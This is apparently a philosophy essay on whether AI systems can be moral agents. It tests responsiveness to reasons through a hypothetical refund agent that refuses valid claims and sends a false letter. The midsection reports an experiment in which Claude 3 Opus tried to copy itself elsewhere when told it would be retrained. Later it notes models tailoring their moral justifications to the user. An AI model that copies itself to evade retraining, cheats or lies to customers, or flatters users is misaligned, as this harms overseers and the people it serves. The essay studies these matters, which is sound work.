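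Huang scored the effect of the wording from −1 to +1. A score of 0 means it makes no difference whether "yes" or "no" expresses support, and −1 means the model answers "no" either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off scored −0.91, based on fewer usable answers than planned. Of that score, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed second.

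GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost free of bias by the same measure, with a score of −0.08. But when it answered with neutral labels, it showed a strong tendency (+0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed. It tended to approve when Huang asked if it approved and to oppose when he asked if it opposed. The usual check, reversing the question and comparing the answers, almost completely failed to detect this. More reasoning reduced the tendency to +0.22.

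Two of Huang's other findings are more encouraging. First, the form of the question mattered most when a model rated the two options nearly equally, and mattered little when it clearly favoured one. We would expect roughly this from something that responds to reasons, since a small influence should change the decision only when the reasons are nearly balanced. Second, when the models stated their decisions in their own words rather than in a single word, those decisions agreed well with their ratings. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from forcing a judgement into a single word. But that would not help the refund agent's customers much, because the agent has to mark either "pay" or "refuse" on a form.

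Small changes to a prompt can also affect comparisons between models and people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models share human moral judgements do not hold.

Experiments that change the facts are closer to what Fischer and Ravizza had in mind. Over 50,400 trials, Xu, Zhu and Yan varied protected attributes (such as those that anti-discrimination law covers) of the people in four dilemmas. All nine models showed significant biases. If such an attribute has no bearing on whom to help, the models were responding to something that is not a reason, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the loan applicants' religion.

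*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* combines relevant and irrelevant facts. Models choose whom a driverless car should spare, and the researchers calculate how much each of nine features affects the choice on average. The features include the number of people in danger, whether they are obeying the law, and how fit they are. Most of us would want the number of people to have a large effect and fitness to have almost none. But neither this method nor any paired test can establish which features *ought* to matter, so someone has to decide that before counting the changes.

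### How much responsiveness is enough

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) thinks that weak responsiveness is enough for both human and artificial agents, and that current models already have some. Weak responsiveness is one of five conditions in her account of digital agency, which also include self-preservation and a stable personality. She points out that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict. If a friend asks what you think of his mediocre novel, you can't be both completely honest and wholly encouraging, and there is no fixed rule for how to compromise. A model that finds a compromise must be tracking what the user wants and why. Sekatskaya then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own.

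She also cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, the model had information that Anthropic planned to train it towards a new objective, and it had a chance to copy itself elsewhere. It tried to do so 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% without that information. This resembles a paired test, because the behaviour changed in an intelligible direction when one fact changed.

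If the result shows responsiveness, however, it is responsiveness to a threat to the model's own values. Fischer and Ravizza required receptivity to some *moral* reasons. They were also right to move beyond the weak standard, because a refund agent could meet it if there were just one imaginable customer it would pay for the right reason. That may be enough to show that the agent is not a mere mechanism, but it could still refuse everyone else whose kettle arrived cracked.

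Gudmunsen sets the first threshold even lower and the second much higher. In his view, every agent is minimally responsive to reasons, because an agent changes its surroundings to achieve its goals and a goal is a reason to do so. When its goals conflict, it also has to weigh them against each other. He counts robot vacuum cleaners and chatbots as agents, but not thermometers. He thinks moral agency requires the capacity to respond adequately to moral reasons, meaning about as well as an ordinary person does. An agent that could respond to only one or very few moral reasons would not qualify.

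Like Himma, Gudmunsen requires only the capacity to respond to moral reasons. A wily agent that refuses to respond to them is still a moral agent, and so is someone who can't act on her reasons because she is tied up. A refund agent that scores low on the paired test may therefore lack the capacity, or it may have the capacity and not be using it. To find out which, the engineers could raise the stakes, for example by telling the agent that a customer needs the money for medicine. If no moral consideration could ever get the agent to use the capacity, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had it at all.

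Gudmunsen's first step is less secure. A goal explains an agent's action but may not count in favour of it. The refund agent's payout target is a goal, but it gives the agent no good reason to cheat anyone. Gudmunsen partly accepts this, since he requires that some of an agent's motivating reasons also be normative ones. But then observing that something pursues goals isn't enough to show that it responds to reasons.

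Semler finds that AI systems have a rudimentary form of responsiveness, but too little for moral agency. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing ethically important features of a situation, recognising them as moral reasons, and controlling one's decisions accordingly. She calls the third ability regulative control, although it is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza called reactivity than to what they called regulative control.

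Her examples of noticing form a rough scale. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids bumping into people, but it would avoid a chair the same way. MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, weighs patients' autonomy, their good and the avoidance of harm, but only after someone has entered a value for each. A chatbot notices much more, and may refuse a request for being racist even when nobody has asked about racism. Semler adds that such sensitivity must be reliable across the system's tasks. The refund agent would not meet this requirement if it could spot a cheated customer in an ethics quiz but not while processing claims in a hurry.

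She doubts that a chatbot recognises racism as a moral reason, because its training rewards whatever human raters prefer. She argues that if the raters had preferred sexist answers, the chatbot would have given those instead. That is probably true, but Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the mechanism fixed and changes the reasons, and different raters would have produced a different mechanism. Similarly, a man who respects women might have grown up sexist if his parents had taught him to be, but this does not show that his respect is insensitive to reasons.

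Another of her examples suggests a fairer test. A man refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. We could check this by watching what he does when no women are present. Engineers could likewise tell a chatbot that a particular user would enjoy the joke and that nobody else will see it. If it still refuses, expected disapproval is probably not its only reason, though it may not recognise the reason as a moral one.

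### Thermostats and fixed rules

A thermostat also seems to respond to reasons, since it heats a room when the room is cold, which is when there is reason to heat it. If responsiveness only requires doing something different when the reasons are different, a thermostat is responsive to reasons.

One could reply, correctly on Fischer and Ravizza's account, that a thermostat doesn't *recognise* the cold as a reason, but this takes us back to the dispute about which systems have beliefs. A better answer, because we can check it from behaviour, is that the thermostat responds to a very narrow range of reasons. It ignores whether the room is empty, has a window open, or contains a patient with a fever, all of which bear on whether to heat it.

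This also exposes a weakness in the paired test. The fixed-rule refund program, which pays small claims that come with a receipt, would get a perfect score if the engineers changed only whether there was a receipt, so they also need to change facts that nobody planned for. For example, the courier might admit to dropping the parcel, the manufacturer might have recalled that model of kettle, or the shop might have lost the customer's receipt. The fixed-rule program would miss all of these, while a language-model agent would probably understand most of them and might act on some.

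Range is a matter of degree, so it gives no exact point at which responsiveness becomes sufficient for moral agency. But the same is true of children as they grow up. Range still explains why the thermostat is an easy case, and why we can't dismiss a language-model agent by comparing it to a thermostat.

### Which mechanism to hold fixed

Fischer and Ravizza offered no general rule for deciding when two acts come from the same mechanism. They relied on our ordinary sense that deliberation and hypnosis are different mechanisms. That sense does not help much with a language model, because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

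Lee and colleagues found that the smaller Gemma model preferred the same outcome in 44.0% of pairs when it answered directly, 67.0% when they told it to think step by step, and 18.8% when it gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again. If the mechanism is the trained model, its responsiveness has no single value. If each way of answering is a separate mechanism, we need to know which one produced the decision we care about.

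We may not be able to tell this from the settings either. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5, when set to low reasoning, produced no written reasoning in 99.1% of trials. An auditor who tested the refund agent at that setting and reported how it "reasons" about claims might be describing something that almost never happened.

The test becomes trivial if we define the mechanism too broadly. If the mechanism is the whole underlying model, some prompt would surely get it to refund a cracked kettle, so it would count as weakly responsive whatever the refund agent did. But if we define the mechanism so narrowly that it includes the exact chain of thought that ended in "refuse", the test is impossible to pass, because no fact about the customer could have made any difference.

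I think we should vary only the claims and hold fixed whatever the shop keeps the same from one customer to the next, including the trained model, the instructions, the payout target, the level of reasoning and the form. The agent that dealt with the kettle was this whole arrangement, and a customer can fairly ask how it would have treated a better claim. The drawback is that what we measure then belongs partly to the shop. If the agent becomes responsive when the engineers delete one sentence of its instructions, it is not obvious whether they have given it a new capacity or removed an obstacle to one it already had.

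Whether the refusal that went out when the agent ran out of room came from a mechanism responsive to reasons depends on what we include in the mechanism. If we include only the preset form, it would have produced a refusal whatever the claim, so it was not responsive to reasons. If we also include the deliberation that used up the space, the mechanism was partly responsive, because a clearer claim might have led to a decision in time. The first description seems better to me, because the agent's deliberation never reached a decision for the form to record.

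### Whether acting for a reason already requires it

A defender of the classical account can say that it already requires responsiveness, because Stalnaker defines desire as a disposition to act on one's beliefs. Suppose the refund agent refused the claim because it wanted low payouts and believed that refusing would help. Then, other things being equal, it would not have refused if it had believed that refusing would raise payouts. Nothing acts for a reason if it would have done the same whatever it believed and wanted. The coin-tossing agent fails this test, and arguably the climber's hands do too.

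This reply is correct but limited. It explains why the question about Mary and her asparagus revealed her reason for eating it, but it guarantees responsiveness only to the considerations the agent already cares about, as the agent sees them. A refund agent that cares only about its target may respond to that target perfectly, refusing refunds when this saves the shop money and paying them when the manufacturer bears the cost. Yet it might score zero on the paired test, because who broke the kettle makes no difference to the total.

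The defender could add that anything with beliefs and desires must respond to a wide range of reasons, since we could not otherwise make sense of it. Davidson held something like this about rationality in general. An agent that drew no sensible conclusions from what it believed would not have beliefs. But the embezzler who plans for years also draws sensible conclusions, and he would change his plan if an auditor arrived. He could do both and still not stop on learning that his victim could no longer pay for her medicine.

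## Moral reasons, moral understanding and feeling

An agent can respond to the right facts for the wrong reasons. Suppose the shop replaces the refund agent's payout target with a target for good reviews. The agent now pays valid claims, because cheated customers write angry reviews, and refuses invalid ones, because people who dropped their own kettles rarely complain. It would do very well on the test with paired claims. Immanuel Kant described a similar shopkeeper, who charges every customer fairly because honesty is good for business.

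This agent considers what the shop owes the customer only to predict what she will write in her review. If she could not leave a review, the agent would have no reason to pay her. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) takes a stricter standard from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, which is that someone deserves moral praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right.

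An agent can meet that standard without thinking of its reasons as moral ones. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is stealing and therefore wrong. Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. The standard is low in one respect, since the dog that leaves its dinner to lie beside a crying child might also meet it.

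### Semler's four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) sets a standard for moral agency that the dog doesn't meet. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Such an agent needs four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that none of them requires phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience.

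Semler finds no feeling among the components of the classical account of action. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to hold that belief. Thea can want a marker for writing on the whiteboard without having any feeling of wanting it.

Toddlers lack moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately, including in new combinations. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary must also be able to think that cats are cute. A moral agent should probably also be able to tell moral rules from conventions. To test this, we could ask the refund agent whether the manager's permission would make it acceptable to leave the shop's logo off a letter, and whether it would make it acceptable to lie about a receipt. Someone who sees that permission makes the omission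 acceptable but not the lie has at least begun to grasp what "wrong" means.

Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts: noticing morally relevant features, recognising them as reasons, and adjusting one's decisions to them. Semler separates the first two with an example. Aleks can walk home by a short path, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one. He might notice that the bystander matters morally without recognising the injury as a reason against taking the short path. Another person might know that causing pain is a reason against an action but be unable to see the pain in someone's face.

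Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add an ability missing from these three, recognising when one needs more information. Before the refund agent writes that a receipt is missing, for example, it should check whether it has looked through all the attachments. Refund claims also don't arrive with their moral features highlighted, and Kilov and colleagues criticise most tests for giving models ready-made scenarios that do.

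### Understanding why an act is wrong

Someone following a very good rulebook could notice moral reasons, weigh them correctly and act on them without understanding any of it. Semler compares this person to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols he cannot read. She therefore makes moral understanding a separate requirement and measures it by six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills set out in 2009.

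Suppose that refusing the kettle claim was wrong because the shop owed the customer her money and lied to keep it. For a similar case, suppose that a hotel keeps a guest's deposit by claiming that she broke a lamp, although the lamp was already broken. An agent that understands why the refusal was wrong can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain this in its own words;
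3. conclude that the refusal was wrong, given only the facts about the debt and the lie;
4. reach the corresponding conclusion about the hotel from the facts about the deposit and the lamp;
5. give the right explanation when told only that the refusal was wrong;
6. do the same for the hotel.

Current language models can do much of this in writing. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) defines moral reasoning as finding the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these against each other, and recommending an action that fits the result. It reports that marking schemes written by frontier models for moral cases included 83% to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people, and listed at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations. This is good evidence that models can find relevant facts and turn them into moral considerations. It is weaker evidence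 that they can weigh those considerations, since a long list can make it harder to see which one should decide the case.

Some researchers doubt that such results show understanding. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). It adopts Haas and colleagues' "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

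Hills's account limits this worry because it treats understanding as a set of abilities. A system that could reliably explain and judge new cases would have understanding, not just imitate it. We should worry instead about whether the abilities are reliable and whether they are connected to what the system does. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined both in thirteen models, using a six-stage scale of moral development. Adults mostly reason at stage 4, which appeals to law and social order, while the models' justifications clustered at stages 5 and 6, which appeal to more abstract principles. But some models gave these justifications for choices that belonged to a lower stage.

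So the refund agent might explain well why the false letter was wrong, then send another one. A hypocritical clerk could do the same, and we would blame him more because he understood. Sending the second letter therefore does not show that the agent lacks understanding, but it does show that we cannot infer from a good explanation that moral reasons influence its decisions at all.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks accounts like Hills's confuse understanding with the ability to put it into words. In her view, moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and we sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to say why. A kind but inarticulate grandfather might do badly on Hills's second and fifth tests, while a chatbot trained on a lot of moral philosophy would do well on both. We should therefore give more weight to the chatbot's conduct than to its explanations.

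### Véliz and moral zombies

Hills's list doesn't mention feeling, which Véliz thinks matters most. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and sometimes cheat people, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that AI systems are partial zombies, and that neither they nor full zombies could be moral agents. Her main argument is roughly as follows.

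1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only something that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only something that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. AI systems cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. AI systems are therefore not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove the fourth premise, but adds that she cannot prove it about rocks either. Her argument depends mostly on the third premise, which she supports with David Hume's view that beliefs never move us to act without passions. When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch. She argues that an agent without feelings would have only a list of so-called values, perhaps with a number beside each one. It could not "feel the pull of reason", so it could not change what it does in response to a reason.

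Semler replies that an agent without feelings could still have desires. It might believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. It might even have more desires about other people's good than about its own, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself. People also make some moral decisions coolly, and sometimes have to act against their feelings. Fear and frustration can make soldiers behave worse.

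This seems a good answer to the argument from Hume. Even if beliefs need help from desires, it does not follow that desires must be felt. Many philosophers define a desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, and Davidson's pro attitudes work the same way. Véliz needs a separate reason to think that an unfelt desire cannot amount to valuing something. She can point out that we would hesitate to say a chess program values its queen. But a chess program also cannot explain what a queen is worth to anyone or give up a game to spare a child's feelings, so we may hesitate for reasons other than its lack of feeling.

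Véliz also argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain is like. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie may step back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. A person need not have felt every kind of pain, though. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has some idea of pain from his own life.

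Semler answers that we have a concept of pain that does not depend on feeling it ourselves. An agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She compares this to knowing that sandpaper is rough without having touched any. We can also understand that it matters morally whether someone is a refugee, and that harming an octopus is wrong, although most of us have never been refugees and nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus.

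These examples do not settle the matter, because everyone in them has felt something. Véliz can say that we understand why an octopus's suffering matters because we have suffered ourselves. Semler acknowledges this gap and calls her claim partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She leaves her opponents to explain why knowing *that* pain is bad would not be enough, and why a little experience of pain would help someone understand the rest of morality.

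A real case is closer to Véliz's example. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them stands on your foot and you say that it hurts, she can surely step back for that reason, and we would blame her if she didn't move. Véliz could reply that this person knows other unpleasant feelings, such as grief and nausea. But then her understanding no longer comes from knowing *pain*, and Véliz's argument has to rely on a more general idea of things being bad for someone.

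Much wrongdoing also has little to do with pain. The shop's customer was lied to and lost some money, and she would have been wronged even if she were rich and never found out. An agent without feelings might understand cruelty poorly but fraud perfectly well. If so, feeling would affect how much of morality an agent could understand, but not whether it could be a moral agent.

Semler also imagines a zombie that injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. She doubts we should excuse the zombie merely because it does not know what being harmed feels like. But the case mostly restates the disagreement, because a zombie by definition does everything we do. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in what one can do will say the zombie understands, and Véliz will disagree.

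She also has a practical reason for resisting. If people treat software as a moral agent, the companies that built it may escape blame, and we cannot really punish something that feels nothing. These are good reasons to be careful about what we call a moral agent, but they aren't evidence about whether an agent without feelings can understand right and wrong.

### Being conscious of a reason

Some arguments that blame requires consciousness have little to do with feeling. In *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, Hatcher argues that we can blame someone only for a response to a reason he is conscious of, because blame requires the kind of control distinctive of persons, and that control requires being conscious of one's reason. He begins with Ken Parks, a Canadian who drove to his mother-in-law's house in 1987 and killed her, apparently while sleepwalking.

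Parks could feel pain and sympathy when awake, so Véliz's premises do not explain why we should excuse him. He seems to have lacked access consciousness. A mental state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other uses. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, and a zombie would have it.

If being conscious of a reason only means having access to it, a language-model agent might qualify. Suppose the refund agent notes in its chain of thought that the receipt is in the file, predicts from this that the customer will appeal, and words its reply to discourage her. The agent can use this information in planning, whereas Parks apparently could not use his knowledge of whom he was attacking. If Hatcher's requirement also involves felt awareness, it faces the same questions as Véliz's.

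### Psychopathy

Psychopaths are the closest human example of an agent that knows about morality but does not feel it. They can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently, yet show little remorse or sympathy. People disagree about what psychopaths lack.

On one reading, psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons as moral. They know what other people call wrong, much as an atheist may know which foods a religion forbids, but have no moral convictions of their own. Véliz adopts this reading and cites the philosophers Neil Levy and Michael McKenna, who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. On the other reading, psychopaths understand that what they do is wrong but do not care enough to stop, which would make them moral agents, though bad ones.

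The philosopher Elisa Aaltola favours an explanation based on empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else is feeling, while affective empathy is sharing the feeling. Psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Autistic people, on the account Aaltola uses, have the opposite profile and are plainly moral agents. She concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy, which in turn requires consciousness. Jeanette Kennett had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from autism, because she took autistic people to lack empathy in general but to be capable of moral deliberation.

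Semler points out that psychopaths also have other problems, particularly in governing their own behaviour over time, so even if they are not moral agents, a lack of affective empathy may not be the reason. This objection is fair, because testing whether affective empathy is necessary would require people who lacked it but were otherwise normal, and psychopaths are not.

Psychopaths are also an awkward example for Véliz, because they do feel pleasure and pain. She answers that feeling is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous. This answer is consistent, but if psychopaths fail to be moral agents although they can feel, their case cannot show that feeling is what an AI system lacks.

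The difference between the two readings matters more for how we should test an AI system. Someone who sees moral rules as other people's conventions should think that permission changes whether an act is wrong, whereas someone who understands but does not care should say the act is still wrong and do it anyway. The question about lying with the manager's agreement would help us distinguish them, but it would not be enough by itself, because a clever psychopath, or a model trained on essays about moral psychology, could learn which answer we were looking for.

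### Whether a machine needs a moral code

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could not make moral judgements, however good their software became. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) summarises their first argument in three lines.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
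3. A machine therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

For Purves and his co-authors, morality is codifiable if universal rules could capture it so well that even a person with no moral education could apply them competently in any situation. Many philosophers doubt that morality is codifiable. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully we drew up the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. Purves and his co-authors supported the first premise with Hubert Dreyfus's claim that computers must either follow strict rules or behave arbitrarily.

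Semler replies that this is a problem about how people program machines, not about consciousness. Philosophical Disquisitions answers more specifically that engineers can have a machine work out its own principles from many examples. This has since become the usual way to build AI systems. For example, nobody wrote the refund agent a rule for each way a refusal might be unfair. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read moral categories from models' internal activity, which suggests that models can form such categories without explicit moral training.

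A defender of the argument might say that a trained model still follows rules, because every step it takes is arithmetic. Given enough time and paper, a morally ignorant person could do the same arithmetic and reach the same verdict. But these are not *moral* rules, and McDowell gave no reason to think that such arithmetic could never produce good moral judgements. If the laws of physics govern the brain, someone could in principle calculate a wise person's judgements too. So the first premise is false if "codifiable" means expressible as moral principles, and the second is unsupported if it means calculable by any method.

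Véliz gives a more practical version of the objection, imagining a program instructed not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. It would refuse to vaccinate children. We could add an exception for vaccines, but there would always be another case nobody had anticipated. A current language model would probably not make this mistake, but its training may reward answers that people approve of, and approval is also a substitute for being right. Learning from examples thus moves the problem from the rules into the training, where it is harder to see.

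Purves and his co-authors gave a second argument, which does not depend on codifiability. They held that soldiers ought to kill only for the right reasons, that a machine cannot act for such reasons, and that sending one to kill is therefore objectionable even if it chooses its targets as well as a person would. They compared it to knowingly sending a sociopath to war. They assumed that psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, though they acknowledged some evidence to the contrary. They also accepted that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh the objection.

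Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge, so it may be better to use a machine that cannot act for a bad reason than a person who will probably act for a good one. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the argument against using such weapons. These replies concern whether to send people or machines to war, and a reliable machine may be preferable without being a moral agent.

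Purves and his co-authors also did not show that no machine could be a moral agent. Their second argument assumes that machines cannot have the attitudes involved in treating something as a reason, and interpretivists and representationalists disagree about whether they can. If the refund agent can have a belief about a receipt, we would need a further argument to show that it could not have a belief about what the shop owes.

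### Deferring to other people's judgements

Gudmunsen uses an imaginary Moral Decision Machine to show that an agent could respond to moral reasons without a moral code. Its designers collect a vast database of human moral decisions from hundreds of years, with detailed facts about each situation. When the machine faces a choice, it searches for a past situation that was the same in every relevant respect and does what the person did then.

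In a hostage crisis, for example, the machine might begin by copying a cautious negotiator. If the hostage-taker refuses to surrender, the situation no longer matches the one that negotiator faced, so the machine searches again and may find an aggressive negotiator who stormed the building. Gudmunsen concedes that this would look erratic, but thinks the machine would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, because it would be copying people who responded to them.

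The phrase "relevant respect" is difficult to apply because no two situations are identical in every detail, so something has to determine which differences the machine may ignore. Gudmunsen suggests that a driver who is using a phone may sometimes be treated like any other distracted driver. That is often reasonable, but deciding when takes moral judgement. If the designers decide in advance, they have written part of a moral code after all. If the machine decides, it needs an ability that the database does not explain.

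Gudmunsen nevertheless denies that the machine would be a moral agent, because it relies on moral deference, which means taking someone else's word as sufficient for a moral belief. Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Without thinking about them further, she believes a reliable friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Many philosophers find this troubling, although they would not mind if Eleanor took a friend's word about train times.

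They disagree about why. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Eleanor might not see, for instance, what her new belief implies about eating chicken. Others say it is hard to know whose moral judgement to trust. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen think a belief acquired this way does not express the person's own character or deepest self.

Gudmunsen applies only the last explanation to his machine. He thinks it has good reason to trust people, since it has no moral judgement of its own, and that it must have understanding because it responds to moral reasons. In his view, though, it cannot be responsible because it lacks autonomy. His claim about understanding is hard to accept, because he also says the machine might be unable to identify or understand the reasons it acts on. The machine is much like Semler's person with the rulebook. It could repeat an explanation someone once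 gave, but could not work out from the facts why an act was wrong.

Lack of understanding also seems a better reason than lack of autonomy for denying that the machine is a moral agent. Eleanor is still a moral agent when she takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, and we can criticise her if she believes this and goes on eating it. We can also criticise a clerk who cheats customers because he accepts whatever his manager says about right and wrong. Both could have thought for themselves, but the machine can only reason from other people's decisions.

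Gudmunsen suggests that his conclusion may extend to systems that learn from human feedback and, as a borderline case, to language models. He compares language models to his machine because both depend on large amounts of human data. But training changes a language model, which then ordinarily handles new cases without searching its training text for a match. Learning from other people's judgements differs from deferring to them. Children also learn morality largely by being told, and critics of moral deference do not object to that.

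Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard, by which an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it derives moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds that they conflict. Lu thinks that current language models only reflect the principles of their designers and users. He compares them to Deep Blue, a chess computer that relied on human-designed rules for evaluating positions, and hopes for AI systems more like AlphaGo, whose successors invented new strategies by playing against themselves.

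The comparison is incomplete because a program can teach itself Go from rules that determine who won, but no similar rules determine whether a system was right to break a promise. We also don't ask people to derive their own principles. Most of us got ours from our parents and friends, and we still do wrong when we violate them. Lu offers his standard as a way to recognise a new kind of ethics and leaves open what full moral agency requires, so the standard need not apply to the refund agent.

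We could test for deference more directly by giving the agent a good reason that conflicts with other people's opinions. Suppose the engineers tell the refund agent that most shops refuse claims like the customer's, but also show it the receipt and the shop's promise to pay. An agent that only defers should follow the majority, while one that understands why refusing would be wrong should be able to say what the other shops have overlooked, unless they know something it doesn't. The engineers should use unfamiliar cases so that the agent can't repeat a well-known answer.

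There is some reason to expect poor results. *Tracing Moral Foundations* describes research by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. It also reports gaps between the general principles models accept and their judgements about particular cases. A model that defends honesty to one user and loyalty to another may be deferring to each, even though it learned about both values from millions of people.

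### What the classical account already includes

A defender of the classical account can accept much of this without adding to the account. Acting for a moral reason *as* a moral reason already requires some moral concepts, but no particular feeling, since Davidson's pro attitudes include settled principles as well as urges.

Moral understanding is harder to find in the account. Anscombe's question "Why did you do that?" is about what an agent was aiming at, whereas Hills's tests are about why the act was right or wrong. The refund agent could truthfully answer Anscombe's question by citing its payout target, yet be unable to explain why refusing the claim was right or wrong. It would still have refused intentionally and for a reason, just as a toddler who cannot say why biting is wrong still bites her brother to get his truck.

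## Doing wrong, being responsible and being held responsible

Many people would say that a toddler who bites her brother does something wrong but is too young to be responsible for it. If they are right, "moral agent" can mean either something that can do wrong or something that can deserve blame for doing wrong. An AI system might then be able to do wrong without being responsible for anything.

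### Semler's two kinds of moral agent

Semler makes this distinction by dividing her four capacities into two pairs. A deontic moral agent, whose acts can be right or wrong, needs only some moral concepts and the capacity for intentional action. A responsible moral agent, who can also deserve praise or blame, must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

By this standard the toddler did nothing wrong, because she has no moral concepts. She may share her toys, but only because other children then play with her, and she would stop if refusing got her more playtime. Suzie, an older child who punched a classmate, knew that hitting people is wrong, so her punch was wrong even if she didn't yet understand morality well enough to be responsible for it. Semler puts Lennie, from the novel *Of Mice and Men*, in the same category. Lennie, who has a serious cognitive impairment,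 kills animals and eventually a person without meaning to, and he knows to some extent that he has done wrong.

One might call Suzie and Lennie partly responsible instead of adding a category. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas someone's acts either are open to moral assessment or are not. She also points out that an agent can do a particular wrong act without being responsible for it, as when someone forces Kanav to steal a coworker's dog. She infers that there could be agents who are not responsible for any of their wrong acts.

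Kanav is not an ideal example, because taking the dog may have been right if the threat was serious enough. Himma's case of B, who throws a punch after A has drugged him into a rage, works better. B's punch was wrong, and we excuse him even though he meets Davidson's two conditions.

Another objection is that we call children's acts wrong only to teach the children. Semler answers that two adults can agree that Suzie did wrong even if neither will ever meet her, so the remark teaches nobody. We also say that adult psychopaths did wrong, even when we don't expect any lesson to change them.

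Semler's reason for requiring moral concepts is less convincing. She says it would be unfair to hold agents to standards they cannot understand. But unfairness is a reason not to blame someone, and she introduced the distinction to allow for wrong acts that it would be unfair to blame someone for. So someone can accept everything she says about fairness and still think the toddler's bite was wrong. Semler could reply that moral demands do not even apply to someone who cannot grasp them, much as a dog that knocks over a chess piece has not made an illegal move. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a claim about what moral demands are rather than on her claim about fairness.

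Semler also sets a high standard for responsibility. She accepts that Huckleberry Finn responds to moral reasons when he helps Jim, but denies that he deserves praise, because he is a teenager who does not understand why helping is right.

Semler denies that current AI systems have intentions, so for her the refund agent is neither kind of moral agent. Even if we grant it intentions, the version that could not see anything wrong with cheating a customer has no moral concepts, so its refusal did harm but was not wrong. Another version with intentions might say correctly that lying about a receipt is wrong even with the manager's permission, yet never change a decision because of this. Writing the false letter would then be wrong, but the agent would not be responsible for it.

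This matters for what philosophers of technology call a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fully responsible for something an AI system did, although a person who did the same thing would be. Semler thinks a genuine gap requires a wrong act. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it walks off with the money, the only wrong act is the manager's. If an official lets a child hand out welfare benefits, the child may do wrong by doing so unfairly. The official is responsible for choosing the child, but nobody is responsible for the unfairness.

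On this view, a gap could arise with the version of the refund agent that has moral concepts but not with the version that lacks them. The customer may not see why that should matter, since she loses the same amount of money either way, and in both cases perhaps nobody at the shop could have foreseen what the payout target would lead to.

### Three ways of being responsible

The philosopher David Shoemaker divides responsibility itself into three kinds. As Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, each kind concerns a different feature of the agent:

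- attributability concerns its character;
- answerability concerns its judgements about what to do;
- accountability concerns its regard for other people.

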